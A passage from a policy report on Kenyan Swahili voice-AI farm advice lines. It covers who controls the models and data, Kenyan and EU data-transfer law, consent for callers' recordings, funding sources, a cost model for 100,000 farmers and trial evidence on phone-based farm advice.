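| Voice recordings | Whoever holds the device or server, subject to the caller's legal rights | The holder | The caller, by withdrawing consent |
| Speech models (Sauti) | MsingiAI, building on other developers' models | Anyone with the files and the skills, within the licences | Nobody in practice, once an operator has copies under an open licence |
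| Language model (Swahili-Gemma) | Crane AI Labs and Google | Anyone who accepts Google's terms | Google, if the user breaks those terms |
| Connecting software (VoicERA) | Its Indian developers | Anyone | Nobody, for existing copies, though EkStep could stop updating it |
| Training computers (Leonardo) | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body | CINECA, which runs the machine | CINECA and the Italian programme that grants the hours |
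| Inference computers | The owner of the phone or small computer | The owner | The owner |
| Law | Kenya, the EU and, for Google's terms, California | Legislatures and courts | Kenya's Data Commissioner can stop data from leaving the country |

An offline service does well on this test, since it needs no foreign server after installation. Its weakest part is the language model. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) let developers modify and share Gemma, but the same conditions apply to every modified version, including Swahili-Gemma, and to any new model trained on Gemma's answers to behave similarly. Google may restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It may also end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California.

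Google can end the agreement only after a breach, claims no rights over the model's answers, and has no obvious way to reach an offline phone. But a bank or a ministry would obey a termination notice even if Google could not enforce it technically. Crane could remove the problem by rebuilding its model on one with fewer licence conditions. Google's newer Gemma 4 models have a separate licence, which Crane could check first.

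The AI Hub did not specify which Sauti speech synthesiser ran on stage, and MsingiAI has released two on different terms. The first is built on F5-TTS, and MsingiAI tells users to meet that model's licence obligations. F5-TTS's trained weights are licensed only for non-commercial use, so a paid service should avoid this version. The second, *Sauti TTS V2*, has an MIT licence, but the download contains only the Swahili adjustments. It works only with the original Chatterbox model, so an operator should keep copies of both.

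MsingiAI does not name all the sources of the speech used to train its recogniser, so a buyer can't confirm that every speaker agreed to this use.

EkStep Foundation advertises VoicERA as having "no vendor lock-in", which is mostly fair because an operator can run the software on its own machines and change suppliers. But a team that kept the American suppliers in VoicERA's example settings would have a foreign-controlled service, even though the software is open. EkStep also hosts VoicERA on Bhashini, and a Kenyan operator who used that version would send callers' speech to India.

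Most farmers will reach the service over an ordinary phone line, which involves more companies. *肯亞語音AI試接農民電話，混語與口音考驗辨識* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a week-long trial in Busia and Ahero, in western Kenya. Farmers called MsingiAI's voice agent, Nia, from ordinary phones, so their speech passed through a phone company to computers that someone else controlled.

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development wants Monarch, the Africa Compute Fund's platform, to host African models, measure their use and collect payment. That would bring the computers that run the models closer to African users. It would also let Monarch cut off a service over a disputed bill, so African ownership alone does not guarantee that a Kenyan operator controls its own service.

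### Kenya's rules on sending recordings abroad

Kenya's *The Data Protection Act* (2019) is the main law in force. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a farm advice line, the operator would normally be the controller and a supercomputer centre a processor.

Section 4 of Kenya's Act also covers foreign organisations that process the data of people in Kenya. A Ugandan model developer or an Italian computing centre that handled recordings of people in Kenya would fall under it, though the Kenyan regulator would find it much harder to enforce an order in Bologna than in Nairobi.

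That difficulty helps to explain why the Act also restricts transfers. Section 25(h) allows personal data to leave Kenya only with proof of adequate safeguards or the person's consent. Labhuram and Butera, in *Crafting a comprehensive Kenyan IPDT framework*, interpret this as an attempt to stop organisations from escaping their duties by moving data to a country with weaker rules. Section 48 of the Government of Kenya's 2019 Act sets out the conditions in more detail, and regulations from 2021 group them into four possible grounds, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted the Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021* summarises:

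- appropriate safeguards, such as a contract that binds the recipient
- a decision by the Data Commissioner that the destination protects data adequately
- necessity, for instance to carry out a contract with the person
- the person's explicit consent

The sender must record the date, the recipient and the reason for each transfer. A recipient needs authorisation to pass the data on, so CINECA would need it to forward Kenyan recordings to a developer in Kampala.

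Section 49 of the Government of Kenya's Act allows the Data Commissioner to ask a sender to show that its safeguards work, and to suspend or prohibit a transfer to protect people's rights. The *Guidance Note on Cross border Data Transfers* (2026) from her office, the ODPC, defines a transfer as any movement of personal data across international borders. This includes sending a recording from Kenya to a rented server in Frankfurt, even if nobody there listens to it.

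When data processing involves the state's strategic interests, the organisation must use a server in Kenya or keep at least one working copy of the data there, according to *Data Processing Principles*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The 2021 regulations include basic education and health care in this category. A planting advice line could send all its data abroad if it met the other conditions, but a clinic line built from the same software would need a server or a working copy in Kenya.

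Risky projects also need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of what could go wrong for the people whose data an organisation uses. The Government of Kenya's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021* devote a part to these assessments, including prior consultation with the regulator and later audits. Kenya's High Court enforced the requirement in October 2021, when it stopped the rollout of Huduma Namba, a national digital ID, because the government had not done an assessment first.

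### When a recording reaches Italy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds organisations established in the EU, even if the people whose data they handle live elsewhere. If a Kenyan company sends farmers' recordings to Leonardo, CINECA becomes a processor and must follow the company's written instructions, keep the data secure, report breaches to the company, and delete or return the data when the work ends.

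Hiring an Italian processor does not by itself put the Kenyan company under the GDPR. A farmer who wanted her recording deleted would ask the company under Kenyan law, and the company would then have to instruct CINECA to delete it. EU law protects her mainly by controlling what CINECA may do.

A planned agreement between the EU and Kenya would make these movements simpler. On 16 November, EU justice commissioner Michael McGrath and Kenya's Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, announced progress towards a "mutual data adequacy arrangement" (McGrath and Kassait, *Joint press statement*, 2026). Each side would formally recognise that the other protects personal data well enough for it to move between them without extra legal tools. It would be the EU's first such arrangement with an African country. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) reports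 that both commissioners welcomed the end of the negotiations.

The arrangement was not yet in force in late November. The European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides had finished the technical talks and would start their formal adoption procedures. Until both sides complete these procedures, a Kenyan company that trains on Leonardo needs another legal ground for each transfer.

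Kenya's adequacy decision would cover recordings sent to CINECA in Bologna, and the EU's would cover personal data that CINECA sends back. Neither would cover recordings sent to Uganda, India or the United States. Williams (2026) points out in *EU and Kenya launch digital roadmap and move towards data adequacy* that organisations would still have to process data lawfully, collect no more than they need and keep it secure. So adequacy would remove paperwork from the transfer, but it would not give anyone permission to train a model on a farmer's recordings.

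Williams also asks whether anyone will review the arrangement. On the European side, the GDPR already requires a review at least every four years, and the Commission can suspend or repeal its adequacy decision. The EU's highest court struck down two similar arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A careful operator would therefore keep a contract with CINECA that meets the ordinary rules for data transfers, in case the adequacy decision is suspended, repealed or struck down.

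### One farmer's recording

Suppose the bean farmer in Embu calls an advice line whose operator would like to use real questions to improve its recogniser. The law leaves room for choice, but a cautious operator would handle her call like this:

1. Notice. A short message in Swahili tells her that the voice is automated, who runs the line and that the service records calls.
2. Consent. She called for advice, so the operator can use her question to answer it. Training is a separate purpose. After giving the answer, the service asks whether it may keep the recording to improve the system. She presses 1 for yes, and she gets the same advice if she refuses.
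3. Storage. VoicERA can record calls, so the operator has to choose whether to turn this on. It keeps the audio on a server in Kenya, stores her phone number separately and sets a deletion date. Recordings without consent for training go first.
4. Training in Italy. The operator sends only the recordings that callers have released, and logs the transfer. Removing her name and number reduces the risk, but someone who knows her could still recognise her voice, so the file remains personal data.
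5. Deletion. If she changes her mind, the operator deletes her recording in Kenya, tells CINECA to do the same and asks every other recipient for confirmation.

Consent has to be freely given, and rewards can undermine it. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a foreign cryptocurrency project, to delete the iris scans and other biometric data it had collected in Kenya. The project had offered people cryptocurrency for this data and had not done a proper impact assessment. A farm service that gave callers free airtime for recordings could face the same objection, especially if the callers had run out of credit.

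A voice recording is hardest to delete after a model has been trained on it. Every recording slightly changes the same weights, so nobody can remove one voice from the finished model. The operator can, however, leave withdrawn recordings out of the next version. A training run takes only about seven GPU hours, so the operator could realistically promise to retrain every year without them.

But if the operator has published the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. The open licence that protects a Kenyan clinic if a supplier changes its mind also means that a farmer can't fully withdraw her recordings. The consent message should tell her this before she presses 1. For speech synthesis, where a model may reproduce a recognisable voice, operators should use paid speakers with written contracts, not callers' recordings.

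### Kenya's AI strategy

Kenya published its National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030 in March 2025. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, which fairly closely match what the partnership offers. The strategy guides ministries and budgets, but people could not rely on it in court.

Kenya had no general AI law when the strategy appeared. An earlier proposal, the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, would have created a professional body and required people working in AI to register with it. Many developers objected that this would burden small companies and do little for safety.

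A better AI law could fill gaps in data protection law. Bad advice about when to plant may not involve any misuse of personal data, so the AI law could settle who has to compensate the farmer. It could also require public bodies to have a replacement ready before they depend on a foreign model.

### Is a choice of suppliers enough?

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026, Carnegie Endowment) argues that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. Joshi treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts some foreign suppliers and manages the risks. Her main example is a national supercomputer that G42 agreed to build in India. Emirati investors pay for it, American companies supply the chips, and India's rules govern the data. If India accepts this arrangement, Kenya could hardly expect to own every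 layer of its AI systems.

But India has more to bargain with than Kenya. It has a market of 1.4 billion people and many more engineers, so suppliers have stronger reasons to accept its terms.

Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, puts more weight on ownership. His main evidence is Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export order barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic disabled it worldwide to comply. Vota advises downloading small, open models and running them on users' own devices, where no foreign government can turn them off.

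He is right about the technical control, though Google's terms show that a company can still have the legal right to withdraw a model after someone has downloaded it. The two writers' views are also fairly close. Vota accepts that African countries can't realistically train the most advanced models this decade, and Joshi's middle way would make little sense unless a country had some control.

An operator could replace some suppliers much faster than others. Several developers have published Swahili speech recognisers with similar error rates, so an operator who tested two of them in advance could switch in days. Replacing the language model would take longer, because someone would have to check that the new one repeated doses and dates correctly. Recordings of Kenyan farmers could take years to replace. It would therefore be sensible to own the recordings, the approved farming advice and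 copies of all the model weights, and to rent most of the rest.

Gilbert Korir, MsingiAI's founder, goes further than either writer. In a talk he gave through Microsoft, he planned to argue that open, Africa-led voice AI is "the only sustainable path" for the continent's languages. His speech recogniser builds on Microsoft's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that Africans can lead a project that uses much foreign code if the code is open.

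### Criticism of the Mattei Plan and of India's exports

The best-known complaint about the Mattei Plan is that Italy designed it without Africans. When Meloni presented the plan at a summit in Rome in January 2024, Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, said that African leaders would have liked to be consulted. Other critics see the plan as a way to secure gas for Italy and discourage migration, presented as development.

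Meloni replies that the Mattei Plan treats African countries as equals and rejects a "predatory" approach. The voice project partly supports this, because African companies built the language models and can run them without Italy. The supercomputer time supports it less. According to UNDP, the AI Hub and CINECA announced the hours "within the framework of the Mattei Plan for Africa", so a future Italian government that dropped the plan might drop the hours too. African developers would then keep their existing models but need other computers to improve them.

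India's export of digital public infrastructure faces a different criticism, based on Aadhaar. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera have documented poor Indians losing food rations when fingerprint checks or record matching failed. A country that copies such a system may copy this harm too, and may come to depend on a small group of Indian technologists who write the standards and maintain the code.

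Defenders of the Indian approach reply that open code lets each country inspect the system, change it and reject the parts it dislikes. This is a good answer for VoicERA, which can advise callers without identifying them. It is less convincing for the wider farm platform in Ethiopia, which gives farmers unique identity numbers. Kenya could adopt VoicERA without the farm platform, and it has good reason to be careful after Huduma Namba.

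A service built on open code still depends on the people who maintain it. If nobody in Nairobi understands VoicERA well enough to fix it during a planting season, the right to change the code is of little use. An outsider could check for this dependence by finding out whether the people who repair faults in the Kenyan service work for a Kenyan organisation.

### Many partners, or scattered effort

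Kenya has signed or discussed AI cooperation agreements with many other partners. In November it agreed with the EU to link their AI developers, with language diversity and agriculture as priorities. That agreement overlaps heavily with the three-country partnership. Kenya and the EU will also explore a shared computing facility for Kenyan start-ups and researchers. Williams notes that the joint text leaves out where the facility would be, who would pay for it and how Kenyans would get priority.

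France also brought Kenya into Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest that Kenya and other governments backed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Microsoft's Nairobi laboratory built the model that Sauti uses, and Microsoft also planned the large data centre with G42 that has since stalled. In September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026).

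A deal with the United States is still only a proposal. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) urges Washington to offer Kenya the kind of technology agreement it already has with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. She warns that delay could let competing technology "become entrenched", especially China's. Her article is evidence of Kenya's bargaining power, because it shows that outsiders think they could lose the country to a rival. But an American system could become just as entrenched as a Chinese one.

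Having several partners gives Kenya more control when they can replace one another. If both Leonardo and a Kenyan machine could train the same recogniser, neither supplier could dictate terms. Partners who each bring a separate pilot, file format and reporting system mostly create work for the same few officials. Some partners also add less choice than they appear to. Italian and EU computing time could come from the same machines, because Leonardo belongs to the EU's network of AI Factories. A contract with Anthropic or Microsoft would remain subject to American export orders, however many other partners Kenya had.

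Kenya's government could check how much it depends on single suppliers by trying to list two tested suppliers for each layer of a service. It could probably name two for Swahili speech recognition now, but it would struggle to name a second source of large-scale training computers that a small company could afford.

State control of recordings is also different from control by the farmers who call. Keeping recordings in Nairobi protects farmers from foreign companies more than from their own government, because Kenya's data protection rules include exemptions for national security and the public interest. Deleting recordings quickly protects farmers from both companies and the government.

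### Terms to put in the contracts

The February letter is not binding, so any protection has to come from the contracts for individual services. These terms would cover the weak points above:

| Subject | What the contract should provide |
|---|---|
| Data | The Kenyan operator controls recordings, transcripts and corrections. Suppliers may train their own models on them only with the operator's written agreement and the caller's consent. |
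| Location | The supplier lists every company and country that receives the data, and asks before adding one. |
| Licences | Code and weights come under open licences that the owner cannot revoke at will. The operator keeps complete copies, including any base models. |
| Phone number | The operator or a public body holds the number that farmers dial. |
| Right to move | The supplier hands over all data and settings in common formats within 30 days, without a fee. |
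| Exit | The supplier gives six months' notice, helps with the change, then deletes its copies and confirms this in writing. |
| Disputes | Kenyan law applies, and hearings take place in Nairobi. |

The phone number is easy to overlook, but an operator that replaced every model and server in a month could still lose its callers if the departing supplier kept the number they knew.

Small companies may accept all these terms. Google will not rewrite its standard licence for a Kenyan farm service, so the operator can only decide whether to use the model under that licence. If a supplier refuses them, a ministry should at least know which layer it could lose and have a replacement ready.

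The operator also needs to practice using an exit clause. Once a year, it could disconnect one supplier for a day, run the line on the replacement and publish the share of calls the line still answered correctly.

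## Paying for the services

The partners have not announced a budget for the February letter, and there probably isn't one. The best evidence is Italy's annual report to parliament on the Mattei Plan, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del Piano Mattei* (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2026). It lists sums for most of the plan's projects, down to about €400,000 for Italian language teaching, but none for the letter with India and Kenya.

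The money for the 15 use cases therefore has to come from other programmes. Officials mention sums alongside the partnership, some of them budgeted and others only hoped for.

### Which money is real

The most certain figure is for the AI Hub's own budget, which the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri puts at €14.9 million over three years from Italy's industry ministry. When the government approved the Hub, Decode39's *New Italy's AI hub drives sustainable growth in Africa* reported a matching €5 million a year from the state budget. But the Hub works in 18 countries and hopes to support up to 15 accelerator programmes by 2028. Split equally, the budget would give each country about €276,000 a year.

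In September, Kenya's foreign ministry said that Italy had committed 10 billion shillings to AI infrastructure in 14 African countries, according to Capital FM's *Italy Commits Sh10 Billion to Ai Infrastructure in Africa* (2026). At the exchange rate in *Kenya Secures €102 Million EU Funding* (2026), that is about €67 million, more than four times the Hub's budget. The ministry did not say over what period Italy would spend the money, and it did not mention the February letter.

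No Italian announcement of this sum has been found. Italy's report to parliament covers only the period to the end of June, so it could not include a promise made in September. The closest item in its chapter on digital infrastructure is the Digital Flagship programme, which is meant to raise up to €80 million, but for Ghana, Mozambique, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, not Kenya.

The 10 billion shillings may be a total of older promises. The Mattei Plan had 14 partner countries until March 2026, when it grew to 18. The Hub's budget and the €50 million that Harmonic Innovation Group reportedly promised in February also add up to about €65 million, which is close to 10 billion shillings, though this could be a coincidence. Until an Italian ministry confirms the 10 billion shillings, it is safer to treat the sum as a pledge.

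The Harmonic funding is also uncertain. Lusige (2026), in *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 backs 130 innovators, targets 45 million AI jobs*, describes a programme that will offer start-ups capital, technical support and access to markets, but does not say how much money is available. A company running such a fund would also expect a return, so the funding suits a business with paying customers better than a free advice line.

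The Gates Foundation, which supports the 100-pathways campaign, has far more to spend. It plans to put at least $1 billion into AI over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). About 10% is for agriculture and another 10% is for digital foundations such as data in neglected languages, or roughly $50 million a year worldwide for each. Both cover work the partners want to do, but the foundation has not promised them any of the money.

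In the table, "pledged" means someone has publicly promised the money, and "committed" means a budget or contract sets it aside. A "target" is a sum the organisers hope to raise from others.

| Source | Amount | Status | Link to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter itself | None announced | – | – |
| AI Hub | €14.9 million over three years | Committed | Italy acts through the Hub |
| Cloud credits from Microsoft and Amazon | About $3 million | Committed, in services | Through the Hub |
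| Italian AI infrastructure | 10 billion shillings (about €67 million) | Pledged, according to Kenya | None stated |
| Harmonic Innovation Group | €50 million | Pledged | Same forum in Nairobi |
| Gates Foundation | At least $1 billion over two years | Pledged | Supports the wider campaign |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion | Target | Shares the Hub as an organiser |

None of these sources has a published figure for money spent on the 15 use cases.

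### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and UNDP launched at the Nairobi forum, has the largest figure attached to it, but it is not a fund with $10 billion in it. The Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Datapoints and Web stats Nairobi AI Forum* (2026) calls the February event a "co-design launch", meaning that the organisers had begun to plan the initiative with companies.

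The plan became clearer in October, after a UNDP delegation led by the Hub's director, Massally, spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan. UNDP then described three stages for each country:

1. Analysts study where AI could raise productivity.
2. The organisers pick public and private projects and prepare them until they are ready for financing.
3. A shared platform brings governments and investors together to pay for them.

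A Kenyan voice line could enter at the second stage. Its operator might have a working service but neither the audited accounts nor the signed agreement with a ministry that a lender would want. Help with such preparation can benefit a small company more than another grant.

The organisers want to arrange $1 billion a year for ten years. They will start with five countries, which UNDP did not name, and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. Across twenty countries, the funding would average $50 million a year each, to cover everything from farm advice to factory maintenance systems.

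Most of this money has to come from other governments, development banks and private investors. It will go into AI infrastructure, entrepreneurship, policy frameworks and skills, according to Fintech News (2026). Private investors usually want a return, but a free advice line has no income to pay one or to repay a loan. It would first need a customer, such as a ministry that pays a fixed fee per farmer.

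According to The Standard's *Ruto courts Italian investors to power Kenya's AI and innovation drive*, Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that Kenya was setting up an AI investment vehicle under the Nairobi International Financial Centre. He invited Italy to lead co-investments in it under the Mattei Plan.

### From 45 million jobs to 25 million

In February the organisers in Nairobi spoke of up to 45 million jobs by 2035. In October UNDP wrote that the initiative could "contribute to" 25 million. The two figures probably measure different things, so the lower one is not necessarily a cut.

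The February figure was inconsistent from the start. The African Development Bank's own release, reproduced in eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026), gives 40 million. That number resembles a forecast in a report the bank published in 2025. Bazara Tech, a consulting firm, carried out the study, according to eTrade for all's *Africa's AI Revolution*. BusinessDay reports that the study projected 35 to 40 million new digital jobs by 2035 if the whole continent embraces AI.

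So the February number was most likely a forecast for Africa's entire economy that the organisers presented as the aim of one programme. The October wording is more careful, since "contribute to" allows for other causes. But UNDP did not explain the change or say whether the 25 million are new jobs, digital jobs or existing jobs that AI improves.

The initiative should not be credited with all of these jobs. Ten billion dollars spread over 45 million jobs is $222 per job, and over 25 million it is $400. Neither amount would pay a worker for long, so nearly all the jobs would have to come from other spending or from growth that the investments set off.

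Counting jobs at all is also a problem because many Africans work informally, without a contract or a registered employer. The think tank CSIS argues in *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy* that the results will depend on how AI strategies treat these workers. A jobs target would not count a bean farmer who earns more because she planted at the right time, since she has no new job.

### Who could pay for a running service

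A Kenyan ministry is the natural choice to pay for basic advice, because the benefits spread well beyond the caller. If a farmer learns to spot a crop disease early, her neighbours gain too. Odisha's government has kept the Ama Krushi service running since taking it over in 2022. But a ministry can cut the budget after an election or a bad harvest.

Donors can move faster and accept more risk. They are well placed to pay for things that later services will reuse, such as speech recordings in smaller languages. They are less suited to paying phone bills for ten years, because most grants have an end date.

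Companies might pay for a service if it helps their main business. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development reported in May that a partnership with Equity Bank, one of East Africa's largest banks, was "under discussion" for Kenya and Rwanda. Hello Tractor, which helps farmers hire tractors, and Shamba Records, a Kenyan farm technology company, were already preparing pilots. The Hub gave no start dates, numbers of farmers or payment terms.

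Each of these companies could gain customers by taking part. A tractor company could take bookings from farmers who cannot use an app, and a bank could find new borrowers. But a farmer who asks whether to plough this week needs an honest answer, even if it is to wait and that delays a tractor booking. An operator that takes a company's money should keep advice separate from sales, tell callers who is paying and let an independent agronomist check a sample of answers.

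Finally, farmers could pay for the services themselves. The partners' demonstration at GITEX Kenya included software for prepaid, pay-per-inference pricing. The user buys credit, much like airtime, and the service deducts a small amount for each answer. An "offline wallet" stores the credit on the phone, so the user can pay without a connection. Monarch, the Africa Compute Fund's hosting platform, would use similar methods to pay the companies that build the models.

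Prepayment gives developers an income that doesn't depend on donors, and it shows whether people value the service. But it also discourages the people who most need help. A farmer can't know whether an answer is worth the price until she has heard it, and farmers have the least money just before harvest. Bill Gates writes in his foundation's 2026 report that if development is left to the market alone, companies will build the best tools first for those who can pay most.

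Splitting the costs could avoid some of this. The state could pay for planting dates and disease warnings, companies for bookings and loan applications, and farmers only for extras such as a detailed plan for one field.

### What a farmers' phone line would cost

The Hub has not published a price for these services in Kenya. The closest guide is EkStep's figure for India of under 1 rupee a minute, about one US cent. The example below compares that figure, assumed to cover both the call and the models, with an assumed Kenyan price of three cents a minute. The service pays for the calls, so they are free for farmers.

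| Input | Figure for 100,000 farmers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 12 per farmer a year, 2 minutes each | Assumption |
| Total talking time | 2.4 million minutes | 100,000 × 12 × 2 |
| Cost per minute | 1 cent, or 3 cents | EkStep's Indian figure, or an assumption |
| Staff | 12 people at $12,000 a year = $144,000 | Assumption |
| Farm advice, testing and equipment | $56,000 | Assumption |

At three cents a minute, the calls cost $72,000. Staff and other fixed costs add $200,000, bringing the total to $272,000 a year, or $2.72 per farmer. More than half of the total pays for staff, who check the advice, correct mistakes and call people back.

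An app that runs on the farmer's phone removes the call charges but adds other costs. Suppose the app needs two more engineers ($24,000) and each user downloads 2 GB a year, which costs the operator 20 cents per user. The next table also shows a service with a million farmers, and assumes that fixed costs only double when the number of users grows tenfold.

| Way of reaching farmers | 100,000 farmers | 1 million farmers |
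|---|---|---|
| Calls at 1 cent a minute | $224,000 ($2.24 each) | $640,000 ($0.64 each) |
| Calls at 3 cents a minute | $272,000 ($2.72 each) | $1,120,000 ($1.12 each) |
| App only | $244,000 ($2.44 each) | $624,000 ($0.62 each) |
| 30% use the app, the rest call at 3 cents | $280,000 ($2.80 each) | $988,000 ($0.99 each) |

For a small service, the choice between calls and an app makes little difference to the budget. If only three farmers in ten have a suitable phone, adding an app raises the total cost slightly, because the operator has to maintain both. With a million farmers, an app-only service costs a little over half as much as calls at three cents, but it would exclude everyone without a good smartphone.

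The price of a call depends more on the number of users than on the technology. The smaller phone service would have to charge about 23 cents a call to cover its costs from prepaid credit. If half the farmers then stopped calling, the fixed costs would be spread over fewer callers and the price would rise to 39 cents, which could drive more of them away. With a million regular callers, the price would be about 9 cents.

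A bank that earned $20 on each farm loan would need to make 13,600 loans it would not otherwise have made to pay for the smaller service. That is about one loan for every seven farmers, so the bank would probably pay only part of the bill.

Fifteen services of this size would cost about $4.1 million a year, most of what the Hub receives annually for all its work in 18 countries. The partners could start the 15 use cases with the money they have, but would need other payers to keep them all running. Whether $2.72 is good value depends on how much each farmer gains, which only a trial can measure.

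### When the grant ends

If a donor pays the full $272,000 for three years and then leaves, a phone line will stop working as soon as the operator can't pay the phone company. An app will keep answering, which can be worse, because nobody will be updating the planting calendar or removing a pesticide that the government has since banned, and the farmer will see no difference. An operator should therefore put an expiry date on the advice in the app, after which it warns the user or stops recommending doses.

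An operator that is short of money may cut staff first. Letting half of them go would save $72,000, as much as all the calls cost, and callers would not notice at first. But mistakes in the advice would go uncorrected for longer, and some could cause a family to lose its crop.

It would be safer to reduce the grant gradually. The same $816,000 could cover all the costs in the first year, 80% in the second, then 60%, 40% and 20%. The money would last five years instead of three, as long as a ministry, a company or the users took on another fifth of the bill each year. If nobody had agreed to pay the first fifth by the start of the second year, the operator would still have time to find another payer or shrink the service.

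## Testing whether the services help people

A bean farmer benefits from an advice line only if she can reach it, it interprets her words correctly and gives correct advice, she acts on that advice, and her crop does better than it would have done anyway. Trials in India, Kenya and Rwanda show that phone advice can change what farmers do, and the Indian trial also found slightly larger harvests. The large trials of AI farm advisers are still running.

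### From a registration to a better harvest

Each step needs its own measure, and each has a more convenient number that can mislead.

| Step | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| She can reach the service | Share of all farmers in the area who can call and get an answer, by sex and type of phone | Downloads and registrations |
| It understands her | Share of real questions in which it gets the crop, place and problem right | Word error rate on sentences read aloud |
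| It gives correct advice | Share of answers that independent agronomists rate correct, complete and safe | Number of questions answered |
| She acts on it | Share of farmers whose actions match the advice, confirmed by a visit or a shop's records | Share who say they found it useful |
| She is better off | Difference in harvest or income from similar farmers without the service | Share who report a good season |

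Downloads and registrations show at most that someone took the first step towards using a service. A farmer may register at a training day and never call, which is one reason MahaVISTAAR's user totals are weak evidence of its value. The Rockefeller Foundation reports more than 1 million installs and 10 million queries for FarmerChat, Digital Green's AI adviser, and quotes a supporter who calls farmers' questions and the app's usability "the real measure of impact". Questions show that farmers use the app, but not that it improves their harvests.

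### Trials of phone advice

The closest test of a voice service was of Ama Krushi, in Odisha. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to join. Ama Krushi phoned these farmers every week with recorded advice. They could also call a free line, record a question and hear an agronomist's answer within a few days.

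Over two seasons, the invited farmers harvested 4.12% more rice than the others, and their yield per unit of land was 1.74% higher. The gains were largest in bad weather. Harvests rose by about 9% in areas with too much rain, and severe crop losses fell by 21% in areas with too little. The service made no difference where rivers flooded suddenly. On average, invited farmers picked up 55% of the calls in the first season and listened to about half of each, so they heard less than a third of the advice.

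These results come mainly from surveys of the first 5,204 farmers. Satellite estimates for the whole group also showed a gain in the first year but none in the second, possibly because farmers had changed how much land they planted. Two of the four authors work for PxD, which built the service, and a third sits on its board. An effect of this size is still believable, because an earlier review of seven digital programmes found an average yield gain of 4%.

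The Odisha trial is good evidence of what spoken advice can achieve on a Swahili or Luganda line once someone has understood the question. It doesn't show how well software would understand the question, because people listened to the recordings.

The best East African evidence is on text messages. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six trials with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in some trials particular fertilisers. They raised the odds of following the advice by 22%. If 10% of farmers would have bought lime without the messages, about 12% would buy it with them.

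Such a small effect can still be worthwhile because a text costs a fraction of a cent. Fabregas and colleagues estimate benefits of about 46 times the cost for a very large programme, though they inferred the harvest gains from agronomic research rather than measuring them. More detailed advice based on local soil data did not increase the effect, and neither did a call from a field officer. This should worry builders of AI services, who often promote personal advice as their main advantage. But a farmer who asks about yellow leaves has a problem that a general message may not cover, so personal advice could still help.

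The trials also show why researchers should check what farmers tell them. Fabregas and colleagues tracked purchases through sales records and discount coupons, and the effect on lime looked larger in surveys than in these records. In one trial, farmers whose answers did not match the records were more likely to name sellers that had not stocked lime at the time.

### AI farm advisers

The most detailed Kenyan evidence on an AI adviser comes from the *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 users by the customer research company 60 Decibels. The interviewers knew what each farmer had recently asked the app but not what advice it had given. They asked what the farmer had done, and analysts then compared this with the advice.

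About two-thirds of the farmers had acted, and 49% had done something that at least partly matched the advice. Only about a quarter had followed it completely. In one case, the app recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies, but the farmer reported buying pesticides.

This method is much better than counting downloads, but the survey had no comparison group. When 78% of users say the app gave them a "much better" season, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the rain. The users were also unusual, since 51% had a university or similar education. Four in five named text search among the most useful features, while only 19% named voice. Their answers are weak evidence of how well a phone line would work for a farmer with little schooling. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that voice was particularly important for less educated farmers in tests of FarmerChat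 in India and Kenya.

Some published claims are much larger. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits another adviser, Virtual Agronomist, with profit gains of "up to 4.7 times". This figure describes the best result, not the typical one, so it should carry little weight beside trials that found gains of a few per cent.

Better evidence should arrive in 2027. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of Farmer.Chat with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Farmers in half of the villages get help installing the app. In each group, farmers in half of the villages also see a video meant to raise their aspirations. The trial runs until March 2027. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes a second trial, in 317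 villages, which runs until the end of 2027.

The Kenyan trial will probably reveal more about farmers' knowledge and practices than about their harvests. If harvests typically differ from the average by 60%, and results within a village are slightly correlated, a trial of this size could reliably detect a harvest gain of about 7% but could easily miss the 4% gain seen in Odisha. Finding no significant change in harvests would therefore not prove that the app has no effect.

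### The Penda Health studies

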